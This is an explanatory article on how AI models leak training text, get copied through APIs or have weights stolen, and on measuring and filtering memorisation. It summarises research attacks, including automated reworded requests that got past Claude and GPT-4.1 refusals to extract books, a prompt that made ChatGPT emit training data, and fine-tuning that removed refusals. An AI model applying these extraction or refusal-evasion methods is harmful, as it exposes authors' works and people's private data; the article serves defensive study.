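# Model exposure management: detecting training-data leakage, overexposed APIs and unauthorised sharing of models

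## Three ways a model can be exposed

Model exposure management means detecting, and where possible limiting, the ways an AI model or its contents reach people the owner never meant to have them. A model's answers can repeat text from its training data. Its public interface can give strangers enough information to copy it, or let them run it at the owner's expense. And someone can take the model's files or pass them on. "Model exposure management" is not a standard term, and the catalogues security staff use classify these losses differently.

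### How developers make and serve a model

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer gathers a very large collection of writing, much of it from the internet, and splits it into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. During training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the right tokens slightly more probable. Further training on smaller amounts of better material, such as sample answers, turns the model into an assistant. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), point out that different organisations often handle the data, the training, the deployment and the finished application. Several of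 them may therefore hold something worth protecting.

A trained model's weights are stored in files. Seventy billion weights at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the files can run the model on their own computers and alter it by training it further.

Some developers publish a model's files, which gives anyone who downloads them the whole model, along with any training text the weights contain. Others keep the files and offer an API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to the model and receives answers. Users then get only the answers, a few kilobytes at a time. Answers vary in how much they reveal. Some APIs return the text with log-probabilities, the model's numerical scores for possible next tokens. Many newer models also write a reasoning trace, the working before the final answer, and many providers hide or summarise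 it because it is useful to anyone trying to copy the model.

### Training text in answers

Memorisation occurs when a model's weights store specific training text that a user can get the model to reproduce. Developers do not aim for it, but they cannot simply switch it off. Vassilev and colleagues cite Feldman's result that a learning system must memorise some of its training labels to come close to the best possible accuracy on new cases.

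Because a model continues the text it is given, a person who supplies the opening of a memorised passage may receive the rest. This is called training-data extraction. It works better the more the person already knows, and larger models are more prone to it. Researchers have recovered fragments of newspaper articles from a single sentence, and others have recovered long stretches of books. A smaller leak comes from membership inference, which tests whether a given text was in the training data. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the text, on the reasoning that it predicts familiar text better. If the training data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, a positive result for someone's record reveals that they have the disease.

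When a model leaks its training data, the person asking gains private details or a work they would otherwise have had to buy. Most of the harm falls on authors and on people whose details are revealed, who may never have used the model. The model's owner faces their complaints. The trace of the leak is the output text, which the owner can identify more easily than outsiders can by comparing the answers in its logs with the training data, since outsiders usually cannot see that data.

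The model's owner cannot undo a disclosure of training text, but can prevent further ones with an output filter, which checks each answer and blocks or changes it before the user sees it. The text still stays in the weights, and removing it properly requires retraining the model without it, from the beginning or from a saved intermediate version. Methods that need less computation adjust the finished weights to cancel the text's influence, but Vassilev and colleagues report attacks that recovered data these methods had supposedly removed.

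### Capability and access through the API

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Unauthorised distillation, which providers also call adversarial or illicit distillation, means distilling a provider's model against the provider's terms. The copyist sends the model many questions, stores the answers, and trains a separate model on them until it imitates the original. *Extract AI Model*, an entry in the American research organisation MITRE's D3FEND security catalogue, describes this procedure.

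A copy made through queries does not have the original's weights. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Jagielski and colleagues showing that queries cannot extract a model exactly, and that even a functionally equivalent copy, which matches the original on every input, is generally computationally infeasible. But a competitor only needs a copy that does well on the tasks customers pay for.

Access to a model is valuable in itself because every answer uses computing time. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in a list of risks from the software security non-profit OWASP, covers both model copying and "denial of wallet", in which an attacker floods a pay-per-use service with requests until the bill becomes ruinous. Other people want free use, and may get it through a model server that its owner left open to the internet or a stolen API key, the secret string a provider uses to identify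 whom to bill. Some resell this access through a proxy network, a pool of accounts that relays other people's requests to a model and hides who sent them.

Someone who copies a model avoids much of the cost of developing one, and someone who steals access avoids the fees. The provider loses revenue or its lead, the owner of a stolen key is billed for the thief's use, and other customers may get slower service. Both kinds of misuse leave traces in the request logs, which record the account, key, IP address, time and number of tokens for each request. But a single request made to copy a model can look exactly like one from an ordinary customer. Copying campaigns show up only as patterns across thousands of requests, and a proxy network spreads those requests over many accounts, which scatters the pattern.

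A provider can cancel a key, close an account, stop returning log-probabilities, or set a rate limit, which caps the requests or tokens that one account, key or address may use in a given time. These measures affect future requests but do not retrieve answers already collected or undo a model's training on them. Vassilev and colleagues also warn that determined attackers with enough resources can get around query limits and the detection of suspicious queries.

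### The weight files

Taking a model's files requires no knowledge of machine learning. An intruder can break into the storage system, an employee can copy the files, or a business partner with a legitimate copy can pass it on. PromptRiskDB's *Exfiltration via Cyber Means*, quoting MITRE's catalogue, describes the intruder's route as exfiltration by "traditional cyber means".

Unauthorised sharing of a model's weights is the most complete loss, because it brings the others with it. Anyone holding the weights can run the model without paying, distil from it, or search it for memorised text, all without output filters, rate limits or logging. Vassilev and colleagues add that an attacker who knows the weights can mount stronger attacks than one who can only query the model, and that further training can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. Those harmed include the owner, anyone whose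 data the model memorised, and potentially the public.

A theft in progress leaves traces in storage logs, which record who read the files, and in network logs of egress, the data leaving a protected network. Sending out 140 gigabytes at once is conspicuous, but attackers may limit the size of each transmission, a tactic covered by the definition in MITRE D3FEND's *Exfiltration*. Once the files are gone, the owner's logs no longer record what happens to the copy, because it runs on someone else's machines. The next sign may be a suspiciously similar model on a public website. The owner can then look for a fingerprint, which is a natural or planted feature of the weights or behaviour that can identify a model's origin. The owner can also run a provenance test, a statistical test of whether one model was derived from another.

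A company can change a leaked password, but it has no comparable remedy for leaked weights. Even if a website agrees to take a copy down, everyone who downloaded it still has it.

### Where the existing taxonomies draw the lines

Three public schemes cover parts of this subject. NIST published its taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) in March 2025 and has announced no later edition, though a correction to the first page of its index of attacks is pending. OWASP issued a new edition of its Top 10 for applications built on language models on August 3, 2026 (OWASP, 2026). MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' techniques against AI systems, moved to monthly releases this year, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). By August it held 170 techniques and 57 case studies, by EC-Council's count in *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026).

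| Exposure | NIST (2025) | OWASP (2026) | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text in answers | Privacy compromise: data extraction, membership inference | Sensitive Information Disclosure (rank 2) | Exfiltration via AI Inference API; LLM Data Leakage |
| Copying through the API | Privacy compromise: model extraction | Unbounded Consumption (rank 6) | Exfiltration via AI Inference API |
| Taking the weight files | No class in the attack index | No separate entry | Exfiltration via Cyber Means |

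NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goal. Extracting training text and extracting a model both count as a "privacy compromise" because both attackers want restricted information, but a defence against one may not protect against the other. Differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits what anyone can learn about a single record, protects against the extraction of training data. Vassilev and colleagues state that it gives no guarantee against the extraction of the model. Their index has no class for plain theft of files, which fits their focus on attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning.

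OWASP sorts risks by weakness in an application. Its heading for disclosure covers much more than memorised text. Respan (2026), a vendor of testing tools, lists retrieved documents, logs, reasoning traces and log-probabilities among the channels that the new edition covers. OWASP puts theft of model weights under a less obvious heading. Its 2023 list had a separate entry for model theft, *LLM10*, which included physical theft and copying of the model. Respan reports that OWASP folded this entry into Unbounded Consumption in 2025 and kept it there in 2026. The 2025 advice on access to model repositories is therefore in the same list as timeouts and limits on input size, and a team that assumes the heading is about bills and server load could easily miss it.

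ATLAS classifies attacks by what the attacker does, which comes closest to how a defender sees the problem. Its technique *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* covers both leaked training data and copied models because both leave through the API, while stolen files fall under another technique. A defender can use this grouping to choose which logs to check, but not to decide what to look for in them, because a memorised page can appear in a single answer, while copying a model takes thousands of answers.

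None of these schemes shows how common each exposure is. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP based a quarter of this year's ranking on incident data and the rest on a vote of practitioners. The data covered 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. But public databases contain only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so they omit undetected thefts of model weights.

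### False alarms and misses

Every detection method in this field makes two kinds of error. A false positive is an alarm about something innocent, as when a filter blocks a common proverb as leaked text. A false negative is a real case that raises no alarm. Most detectors compute a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold, so a higher threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives.

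The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that a detector wrongly flags, and even a low rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to copyists, and its detector catches 90 of the copyists with a false positive rate of 1%. It will also flag about 10,000 honest customers, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine. If the provider tightens the threshold until the rate is 0.01%, the detector will still flag about 100 honest customers but may now catch only 50 copyists. A figure such as "90% detected" therefore means little without the false positive rate and an estimate of how rare the real cases are.

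The errors also differ in how much harm they do. A wrongly blocked answer annoys one user, who can ask again, while a wrongly closed account may stop a customer's business for a day. A missed transfer of weights cannot be undone, which is a reason to accept more false alarms around the storage system than around the chat window.

A detector's operator learns of false positives when customers complain, but can measure misses only by planting cases where the answer is already known. For training data, the planted case is a canary, a unique made-up string that the developer places in the training text. If the string later appears in an answer, the model memorised it, because it could not have come from anywhere else.

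## Measuring what a model has memorised before release

A developer who holds both the weights and the training data can run tests that outsiders cannot. The developer can plant text in the training data and later test whether the model has memorised it, calculate the exact probability that the model assigns to any passage, and train extra copies of the model for comparison. Most of these tests use the probability that the model would write a whole passage word for word, which is the product of its probabilities for each token.

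### Canaries and the exposure score

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, turned the canary into a measuring instrument. The developer takes a sentence with a blank, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, fills the blank at random and adds the sentence to the training data. After training, the developer ranks the planted number among all the numbers that could have filled the blank, starting with the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. If R is the set of possible fillings, the canary's score is:

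exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

Nine digits have a billion possible combinations, and log₂ of a billion is 29.9. A canary at rank 1 therefore scores the maximum of 29.9 bits, and a canary at rank 1,000 scores 19.9. The second result is still alarming because an attacker with the model would need only a thousand guesses to hit the number, compared with an average of about half a billion without it.

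The false positive rate follows from the formula. If the model has not memorised a canary, the canary's rank is random, and the chance of scoring k bits or more is one in 2ᵏ. Half of all unmemorised canaries score at least 1, so a score of 1 is little evidence of memorisation. About one in a thousand scores at least 10, and about one in a million scores at least 19.9.

Ranking a billion candidates takes a lot of computing, so Carlini and colleagues also scored a random sample and fitted a curve to the results. For the nine-digit case, they compared the curve with all billion scores, and the two matched almost perfectly.

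A test that gives the model the opening words and checks what it writes next can miss a memorised secret, although it is simpler to run. In the nine-digit experiment, the canary ranked first out of a billion, but it began with 2 and the most probable digit after the opening words was 0, so letting the model continue would have produced a different number. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which plants codes in the data for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set), also compares likelihoods, because they reveal slight increases even where the generated answers show no sign of memorisation.

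A developer can measure how much repetition a model needs before it memorises something by planting canaries different numbers of times. The amount varies widely between models. Carlini and colleagues planted a sentence containing a made-up social security number in the training data of a translation model with 100,000 sentence pairs. After one insertion, the model was a thousand times more likely to produce the number than it would have been by chance, and after four it had memorised the number fully. They ran the same test on Smart Compose, the Google feature that finishes sentences in emails, whose model had trained on billions of word sequences from users' messages. A canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, and the model showed no measurable memorisation of very rare canaries.

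Training choices also affect memorisation. Two versions of one language model reached nearly the same accuracy, but researchers could extract a canary from one after nine insertions and not from the other. A developer comparing only their accuracy would have missed this difference. Exposure rose from early in training and peaked at about the point where the model predicted new text best, so memorisation was not a result of training for too long, and stopping early did not prevent it.

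According to *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), the canary method has influenced audits of production systems and the adoption of tools such as the TensorFlow Privacy library. But a canary only measures how readily a particular model, trained in a particular way, stores a random string that appears a given number of times. Because random strings are deliberately unlike the rest of the data, they roughly indicate the worst case for rare secrets. They are a poor guide to what happens to real text such as a novel or a news article, which the developer has to test directly.

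### Extraction from a known prefix

In the usual test, the developer takes a passage from the training data, often 100 tokens long, gives the model the first half (the prefix), and checks whether it produces the second half exactly. Most published work uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. This gives the same output every time, so a single attempt is enough for a yes-or-no result.

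Deployed chatbots mostly draw each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can give different answers, and a user can try again. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token ending. The correct next token was only the second most probable, so the output diverged from there on. But with random sampling, the model produced the full ending 16.2% of the time, or about once in six tries.

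Their alternative is to calculate the probability p that a single try yields the exact text. The chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the text appears at least once with probability:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 0.001. One try will almost certainly fail, but 693 tries, which a script can make in an afternoon, give an even chance of success, and about 2,300 give a 90% chance. For a phone number or a card number, a single success is enough if the attacker can check it somewhere else.

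The developer can calculate p without running those tries, by passing the whole text through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Hayes and colleagues compared the formula with 1,000 generations for each of 250 passages, and the results agreed.

One test used 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was in the training data of Pythia, a family of open research models. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the emails from the version with 2.8 billion weights, and unlimited tries raised this to 9.04%. For the version with 12 billion weights, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Greedy decoding can also rank two models in the wrong order. It made Pythia 1B appear to leak more than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model trained on the same data, but under the probabilistic measure, which allows repeated tries, GPT-Neo leaked more at every number of tries.

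Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk that ordinary users will extract memorised text. If extraction must be 99.9% certain, the 2.8-billion-weight model needed more than 169 tries per passage to match its greedy rate. A developer therefore has to decide how many tries to assume and what chance of extraction to tolerate, and should set stricter limits for medical records than for stock phrases.

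With enough tries, a model might also produce a text it had never seen. Hayes and colleagues checked this with 10,000 emails from a collection the model had not trained on. They counted an email as extractable if the model had at least a 90% chance of producing it within 500,000 tries. By that standard, 0.3% of the unseen emails and 4.4% of the training emails were extractable. So luck explains little of the result, although the two collections also differ in style, which could account for some of the gap.

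### Why an average hides the worst cases

Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied this method to 50 books and 17 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers had used for training. They took overlapping 100-token passages from each book, starting a new one every ten characters. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 passages. For each passage, they calculated the probability that the model would complete the second half exactly, given the first.

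Completing 50 tokens exactly is a demanding standard. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would get the whole ending right only 0.5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues ignored anything below 0.01%, a threshold more than twenty times the level at which Hayes and colleagues' unseen emails began to appear.

The share of each book that they could extract at three levels of probability shows how far the results diverge:

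| Model | Book | At least 50% | At least 10% | At least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 43.26% | 75.44% | 90.89% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.12% | 0.28% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 4.40% | 15.00% | 25.48% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.40% |
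| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.26% | 0.32% | 0.34% |

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book but almost none of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel. When researchers prompted it with only the first line of chapter one, it generated the entire *Harry Potter* book, with a word-level similarity to the original of 0.992 out of 1. An older Meta model of nearly the same size had memorised far less of the book. Pythia 12B, which was also trained on the book, had memorised almost none of it.

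Model size doesn't fully explain memorisation. For one well-known sentence from *The Great Gatsby*, the 30-billion-weight version of Llama 1 had a 35.2% chance of completing the quotation, compared with 21.0% for the 65-billion-weight version. Cooper and colleagues suspected that models memorise more of popular books because so much of their text also appears elsewhere in the training data.

The 50 books were not a random sample, and most showed little memorisation in any model, so the results can't be extrapolated to the whole of Books3. They do show that a low average can hide extensive memorisation of a particular work. Average extraction rates across Books3 were low for every model, including the one that could write out *Harry Potter*. A developer who reports only an average will miss the cases most likely to cause trouble, so it makes more sense to test famous works, licensed material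 and known sensitive records one by one. Whether weights like these count as a copy of the book is now a question for the courts.

### Text that a model has nearly memorised

Exact matching misses passages that the model gets right except for one or two tokens. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (2026), Chen and Shokri feed the model the true text one token at a time and count how often its first choice for the next token is wrong. They call this measure k/n-correction, where k is the number of wrong first choices in the last n tokens of the passage.

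In a test on the ten-token endings of 7,000 training passages from seven sources, Pythia 6.9B got every token right in 10.5% of cases, missed one token in 8.2% and missed two in 10.6%. It did so most often with programs from the code-sharing site GitHub, where it got over 40% of endings fully correct.

Chen and Shokri describe the remaining 89.5% of passages, all those with at least one miss, as partially memorised. This label is too broad, because any competent model will predict several of the next ten tokens in a passage of plain English whether or not it has seen the passage, and the paper gives no matching counts for unseen text. A model can sometimes predict all ten tokens, which is only seven or eight words, just because the wording is predictable. Among the passages with misses, a hidden leak is most plausible in those with only one or two.

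Chen and Shokri devised membership decoding to recover them. At each step, it takes the 20 tokens that the model rates most probable and compares their probabilities with those from a much smaller reference model, which has memorised less. It then picks, roughly, the token whose probability increases most from the smaller model to the larger one. A token from a memorised passage may have a high probability only in the larger model, so it can gain more than a common word, which both models rate as probable.

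Averaged over the seven sources, this method recovered between 4.9% and 9.1% of the endings with one miss, depending on model size. For endings with two misses, it recovered less than 1%. It also lost between 12% and 16% of the endings that greedy decoding gets entirely right, because it sometimes overrules a correct first choice. For Pythia 6.9B, running it alongside greedy decoding would raise the share of recovered endings from 10.5% to a little over 11%. Greedy extraction therefore misses some memorised text, but on this evidence the probabilistic method of Hayes and colleagues finds much more of that text than this method does.

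### Membership inference

Extraction tests check whether a model reproduces text from its training data. Membership inference looks for a subtler sign of memorisation, a difference in how the model responds to text it was trained on and text it wasn't. Researchers usually report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher on the test than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test has an AUC of 1.

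The best attacks compare the model under test with reference models. In a method called LiRA, the tester trains many of these models, some with the text in their training data and some without, and records how well each group predicts it. The tester then checks which group the model under test resembles more. This accounts for sentences that are easy to predict whether or not a model has seen them. LiRA requires an enormous amount of computation, and for years researchers did not know whether weak results on language models came from weak attacks or from a weak signal.

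*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), also led by Hayes, tested this by running LiRA on models of up to a billion weights, with reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens. The attack did better than chance, but under realistic training conditions its AUC stayed below 0.7. Repeating the training data made the attack more effective, raising the AUC for a 140-million-weight model from 0.573 with one pass through the data to 0.797 with ten.

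Verdicts on individual texts were less stable than the average results. The researchers trained 127 copies of one model on identical data, changing only the random order of the texts. The overall AUC stayed close to 0.752. But at a false positive rate of 2%, the verdicts on about 18% of the true members were indistinguishable from coin flips across the copies. Under a looser definition of instability, the figure was about 40%. Part of the reason may be that models partly forget texts from early in training.

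Attacks that need no reference models take less compute but do no better. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on OLMo 2, a family of models whose entire training data is public. The best average AUC was 0.68, so the non-member scored higher than the member in about a third of comparisons. Two methods reached that score. One of them, among the oldest and simplest, divides the model's loss on a text (a measure of how badly it predicts the text) by the text's compressed file size. On text from the first and largest stage of training, no method without labelled examples averaged above 0.61.

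Curated maths problems were the exception. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the same simple method reached 0.99 for the largest model. The topic alone can't explain this, since maths discussions from web forums were about as hard to detect as anything else.

Many earlier studies reported much better results, but Shi and colleagues show why those deserve suspicion. If the members are old web pages and the non-members are recent ones, a test can score well by detecting the date rather than memorisation. They matched the two groups on quality, date and vocabulary, and confirmed that a simple word-counting program with no access to the model could not tell them apart. When they removed the matching, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, some rising and some falling.

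### What a result proves

A developer already knows what is in the training data, so for them membership inference measures how much an outsider could find out. For an outsider, a positive result on one text is weak evidence that the model was trained on it, since even a test with a low false positive rate flags many texts that were not in the training data. A negative result is even weaker evidence that the developer left the text out, because most texts in a large training set leave no clear trace.

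A successful extraction is much stronger evidence of memorisation than a failed one is against it. If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage exactly, the passage is in its weights under any sensible threshold for memorisation. Ordinary users may still never see it, because extracting it may require a prompt containing half the passage and thousands of attempts. A failed extraction shows only that the prefixes, lengths and sampling methods tested did not work. Researchers keep finding better ones, including some that worked on commercial chatbots.

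The 2025 experiments with LiRA showed no correlation between the texts most vulnerable to membership inference and those that a standard extraction test could recover. A developer who runs only one of these tests will therefore get an incomplete list of vulnerable texts.

### What a developer can change

Removing duplicates from the training data is the obvious first step, since repetition increases memorisation. Hayes and colleagues tested phone numbers that appeared repeatedly in Pythia's training data and found that extraction rates rose with the number of copies. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorised passages about a tenth as often. These models also needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy, so deduplication has very little downside beyond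 the work of searching the data.

Deduplication has limits. A search for exact copies misses the same article with a different headline, and passages from a famous book remain in thousands of quotations after the extra copies are removed. Membership tests can also detect some text that was hardly repeated. In OLMo 2's data, one set of worked maths solutions appeared 1.25 times on average, and the better tests reached an AUC of 0.90 on it. They reached only 0.62 on ordinary web pages that appeared nine times.

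Scrubbing means deleting or masking personal details before training. Programs can search for patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers. In one of OLMo 2's sources, a collection of academic papers, documents are removed if such a search finds a lot of personal information. In another, a collection of chatbot conversations, names and contact details are masked. Pattern matching works best on details with a fixed format, and much less well on a sentence that identifies someone by their job, town and illness. An aggressive filter will also delete harmless text that the model could have learned from.

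Developers need to mask personal details before training, not just before publication. Chen and Shokri point out that an attacker may start from a document with the personal details masked. If the developer trained the model on the unmasked version, the attacker can use the text before a masked detail as a prefix to prompt the model for the missing detail. A developer can measure how often a scrubber misses personal details by planting invented names and numbers in the raw data and counting how many remain after scrubbing.

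Differential privacy is the only one of these measures that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Take two training sets that differ in a single record, and any set S of possible trained models. A training method M satisfies the definition if:

Pr[M(first set) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(second set) ∈ S] + δ

In differentially private training, ε limits how much one record can change the odds of any outcome, and δ is a tiny allowance for that limit to fail. Smaller values mean stronger protection. The developer limits how far any single example can move the weights and adds random noise to each update. Carlini and colleagues tested several simpler remedies on their canaries, but only differentially private training eliminated memorisation completely, with some loss of accuracy.

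The largest demonstration of 2025 was VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. Its guarantee has an ε of 2 for sequences of 1,024 tokens, which means that a membership test that wrongly flags 1% of unseen sequences can correctly flag at most about 7.4% of those used in training. Google detected no memorisation when it prompted the model with 50-token prefixes from the training data. However, it judged the model to be only about as useful as models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier. The guarantee also applies to each sequence separately, so the model may still learn a person's address if it appears in 500 sequences.

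If tests find a problem after training and the developer cannot afford to retrain, the remaining option is unlearning, which adjusts the finished weights. Unlearning often hides text without removing it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general ability. The treated models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. Rounding the weights to four bits each, a routine way to make a model run on cheaper hardware, raised that figure to 83%.

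A developer who uses unlearning should repeat the extraction test using the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. Moving the right token from first to second place is enough to stop greedy decoding from reproducing a text, but a user could still recover it in a few tries. The developer should also test compressed versions of the model, especially if they plan to publish the weights, since anyone who downloads the weights can compress them by rounding.

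## Catching memorised text in a live model's answers

Once the public can use a model, its developer no longer controls the prompts. Commercial providers guard against leaks of training text mainly by giving the model extra training to decline requests for long copyrighted passages and by filtering its output. Researchers have got around both safeguards, although a good filter stops nearly all exact copying of the text it covers.

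### Leaks from deployed models

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that chat training had hidden ChatGPT's memorised text without removing it. The 2023 model seemed to leak almost nothing in ordinary conversation, but one kind of prompt made it drop its chat style and produce training text 150 times as often. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 training examples for $200 in fees. They could not see OpenAI's training data, so they searched nine terabytes of public web text for each output and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. The prompt worked on no other commercial model they tested.

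Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. In the first phase, they gave the model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue exactly. Gemini and Grok complied, but Claude and GPT-4.1 did not, so the researchers sent those two automatically altered versions of the request, up to 10,000 per book, until an answer roughly matched the book's next words. In the second phase, they repeatedly asked the model to continue until it refused, it reached the end of the book or they reached a set number of requests. Apart from the opening words, all the recovered text came from the model.

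The measure of success was near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that the output reproduces in long, almost exact passages. A program first finds the runs of words that the book and the output share, in the same order. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining passages across gaps of up to ten words and discards any shorter than 100 words.

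near-verbatim recall = matched words in the remaining passages ÷ words in the book

The measure counts two exact runs of 60 and 50 words, separated by one changed word, as 110 words, but it ignores an isolated 90-word quotation. It also leaves out passages that appear in the wrong order, so it tends to understate how much text the model reproduced.

For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the results were:

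| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Altered requests before the model complied | Requests to continue | Cost of continuing | Longest passage (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | none needed | 171 | $2.44 | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | none needed | 52 | $8.16 | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 821 |

These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. GPT-4.1's 4% was about 3,200 words, and the model stopped at the end of the first chapter. When the researchers restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more. Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, but most runs on the 13 books recovered 10% or less. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on July 31, 2025,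 after all four models had been trained, and none of them could continue its opening.

Newer models have since replaced all four. The procedure still worked on some of the systems on December 9, 2025, three months after the researchers warned the companies. The Decoder mentions another extraction test, Carnegie Mellon's RECAP, which covered models of the same generation. The figures therefore don't measure how much current models leak.

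Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the warning. OpenAI had already addressed such tests in its legal dispute with *The New York Times*, which had extracted entire articles from ChatGPT. According to heise online's *Autocomplete*, OpenAI argued that the newspaper had used misleading prompts, that no user would use the models this way, and that verbatim repetition is a rare bug. The book experiments do not show how often ordinary users receive memorised text, since few people ask a chatbot for a novel page by page. But they weaken the argument about misleading prompts, because Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request.

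Customers can also undo a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, which several providers offer as a service. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave them summaries of other books. GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words before fine-tuning, but the longest exact passages afterwards ran to over 460 words. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect, which suggests that fine-tuning on real novels led the models to reproduce text they had already memorised.

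Their headline claim, that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, is much less secure. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that the measure counts any match of five consecutive words. The researchers generated 100 outputs for each passage, about a hundred times as much text as the book contains, so many short matches could be coincidence. The summaries may also have passed on some of the book's wording. Cooper co-wrote the study by Ahmed and colleagues and has a competing measure, but Liu and colleagues' breakdown supports the objection. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 76.6% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. For a few books, though, the leak was large even when counting only long runs. In GPT-4o's outputs, runs of 50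 or more words covered 68.9% of *Coraline*.

An output filter can still catch memorised text after fine-tuning has removed a model's refusals, if the provider also applies the filter to customers' fine-tuned models. Liu and colleagues attribute some of Gemini's lower scores to output filters.

### How an output filter works

An output filter has to check very quickly whether an answer repeats any part of an enormous training set, so it uses an index. To build the index, a program moves a window of, say, ten tokens along the training text, one token at a time, and records every sequence, or n-gram (a sequence of n tokens). As the model writes, the filter looks up the latest ten tokens in the index. If it finds them, it can block the answer or make the model choose a different word.

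The simplest approach is to check the finished answer and generate another if it matches training text. This fails when the model strongly favours the memorised text, because every new attempt comes out the same. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduces a filter called MemFree. Before the model adds a token, MemFree looks up the n-gram that the token would complete. If the index contains that n-gram, MemFree sets the token's probability to zero, and the model picks from the rest.

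A test of the filter on GPT-Neo 6B, an open model with public training data, used 30,000 passages from that data. The model reproduced more than 12,000 of the passages' endings exactly without the filter and four with it. Those four occurred too rarely in the training data to be in the filter's index. Most 50-token answers needed fewer than five substitutions, and 10,000 lookups took about 50 milliseconds on one processor core.

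The index has to fit in fast memory, so MemFree uses a Bloom filter, which records that an item is present without storing the item. The filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add an n-gram, the program runs it through several hash functions, each of which converts the text into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an n-gram, it calculates the positions in the same way and checks the bits there. If any of them is 0, the n-gram is definitely not in the index. If they are all 1, it probably is, but the match could be a false positive because other entries may have set the same bits.

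Its size depends on the number of different n-grams, N, and the false positive rate, p:

size in bits = −N × ln(p) ÷ (ln 2)²

At a false positive rate of 1%, a Bloom filter needs about 9.6 bits per n-gram, regardless of the n-gram's length, and works best with seven hash functions. A trillion n-grams therefore need 9.6 trillion bits, or 1.2 terabytes. Storing the tokens themselves would take 40 terabytes, at ten tokens per n-gram and four bytes per token. Reducing the false positive rate to one in a million triples the filter's size to 3.6 terabytes.

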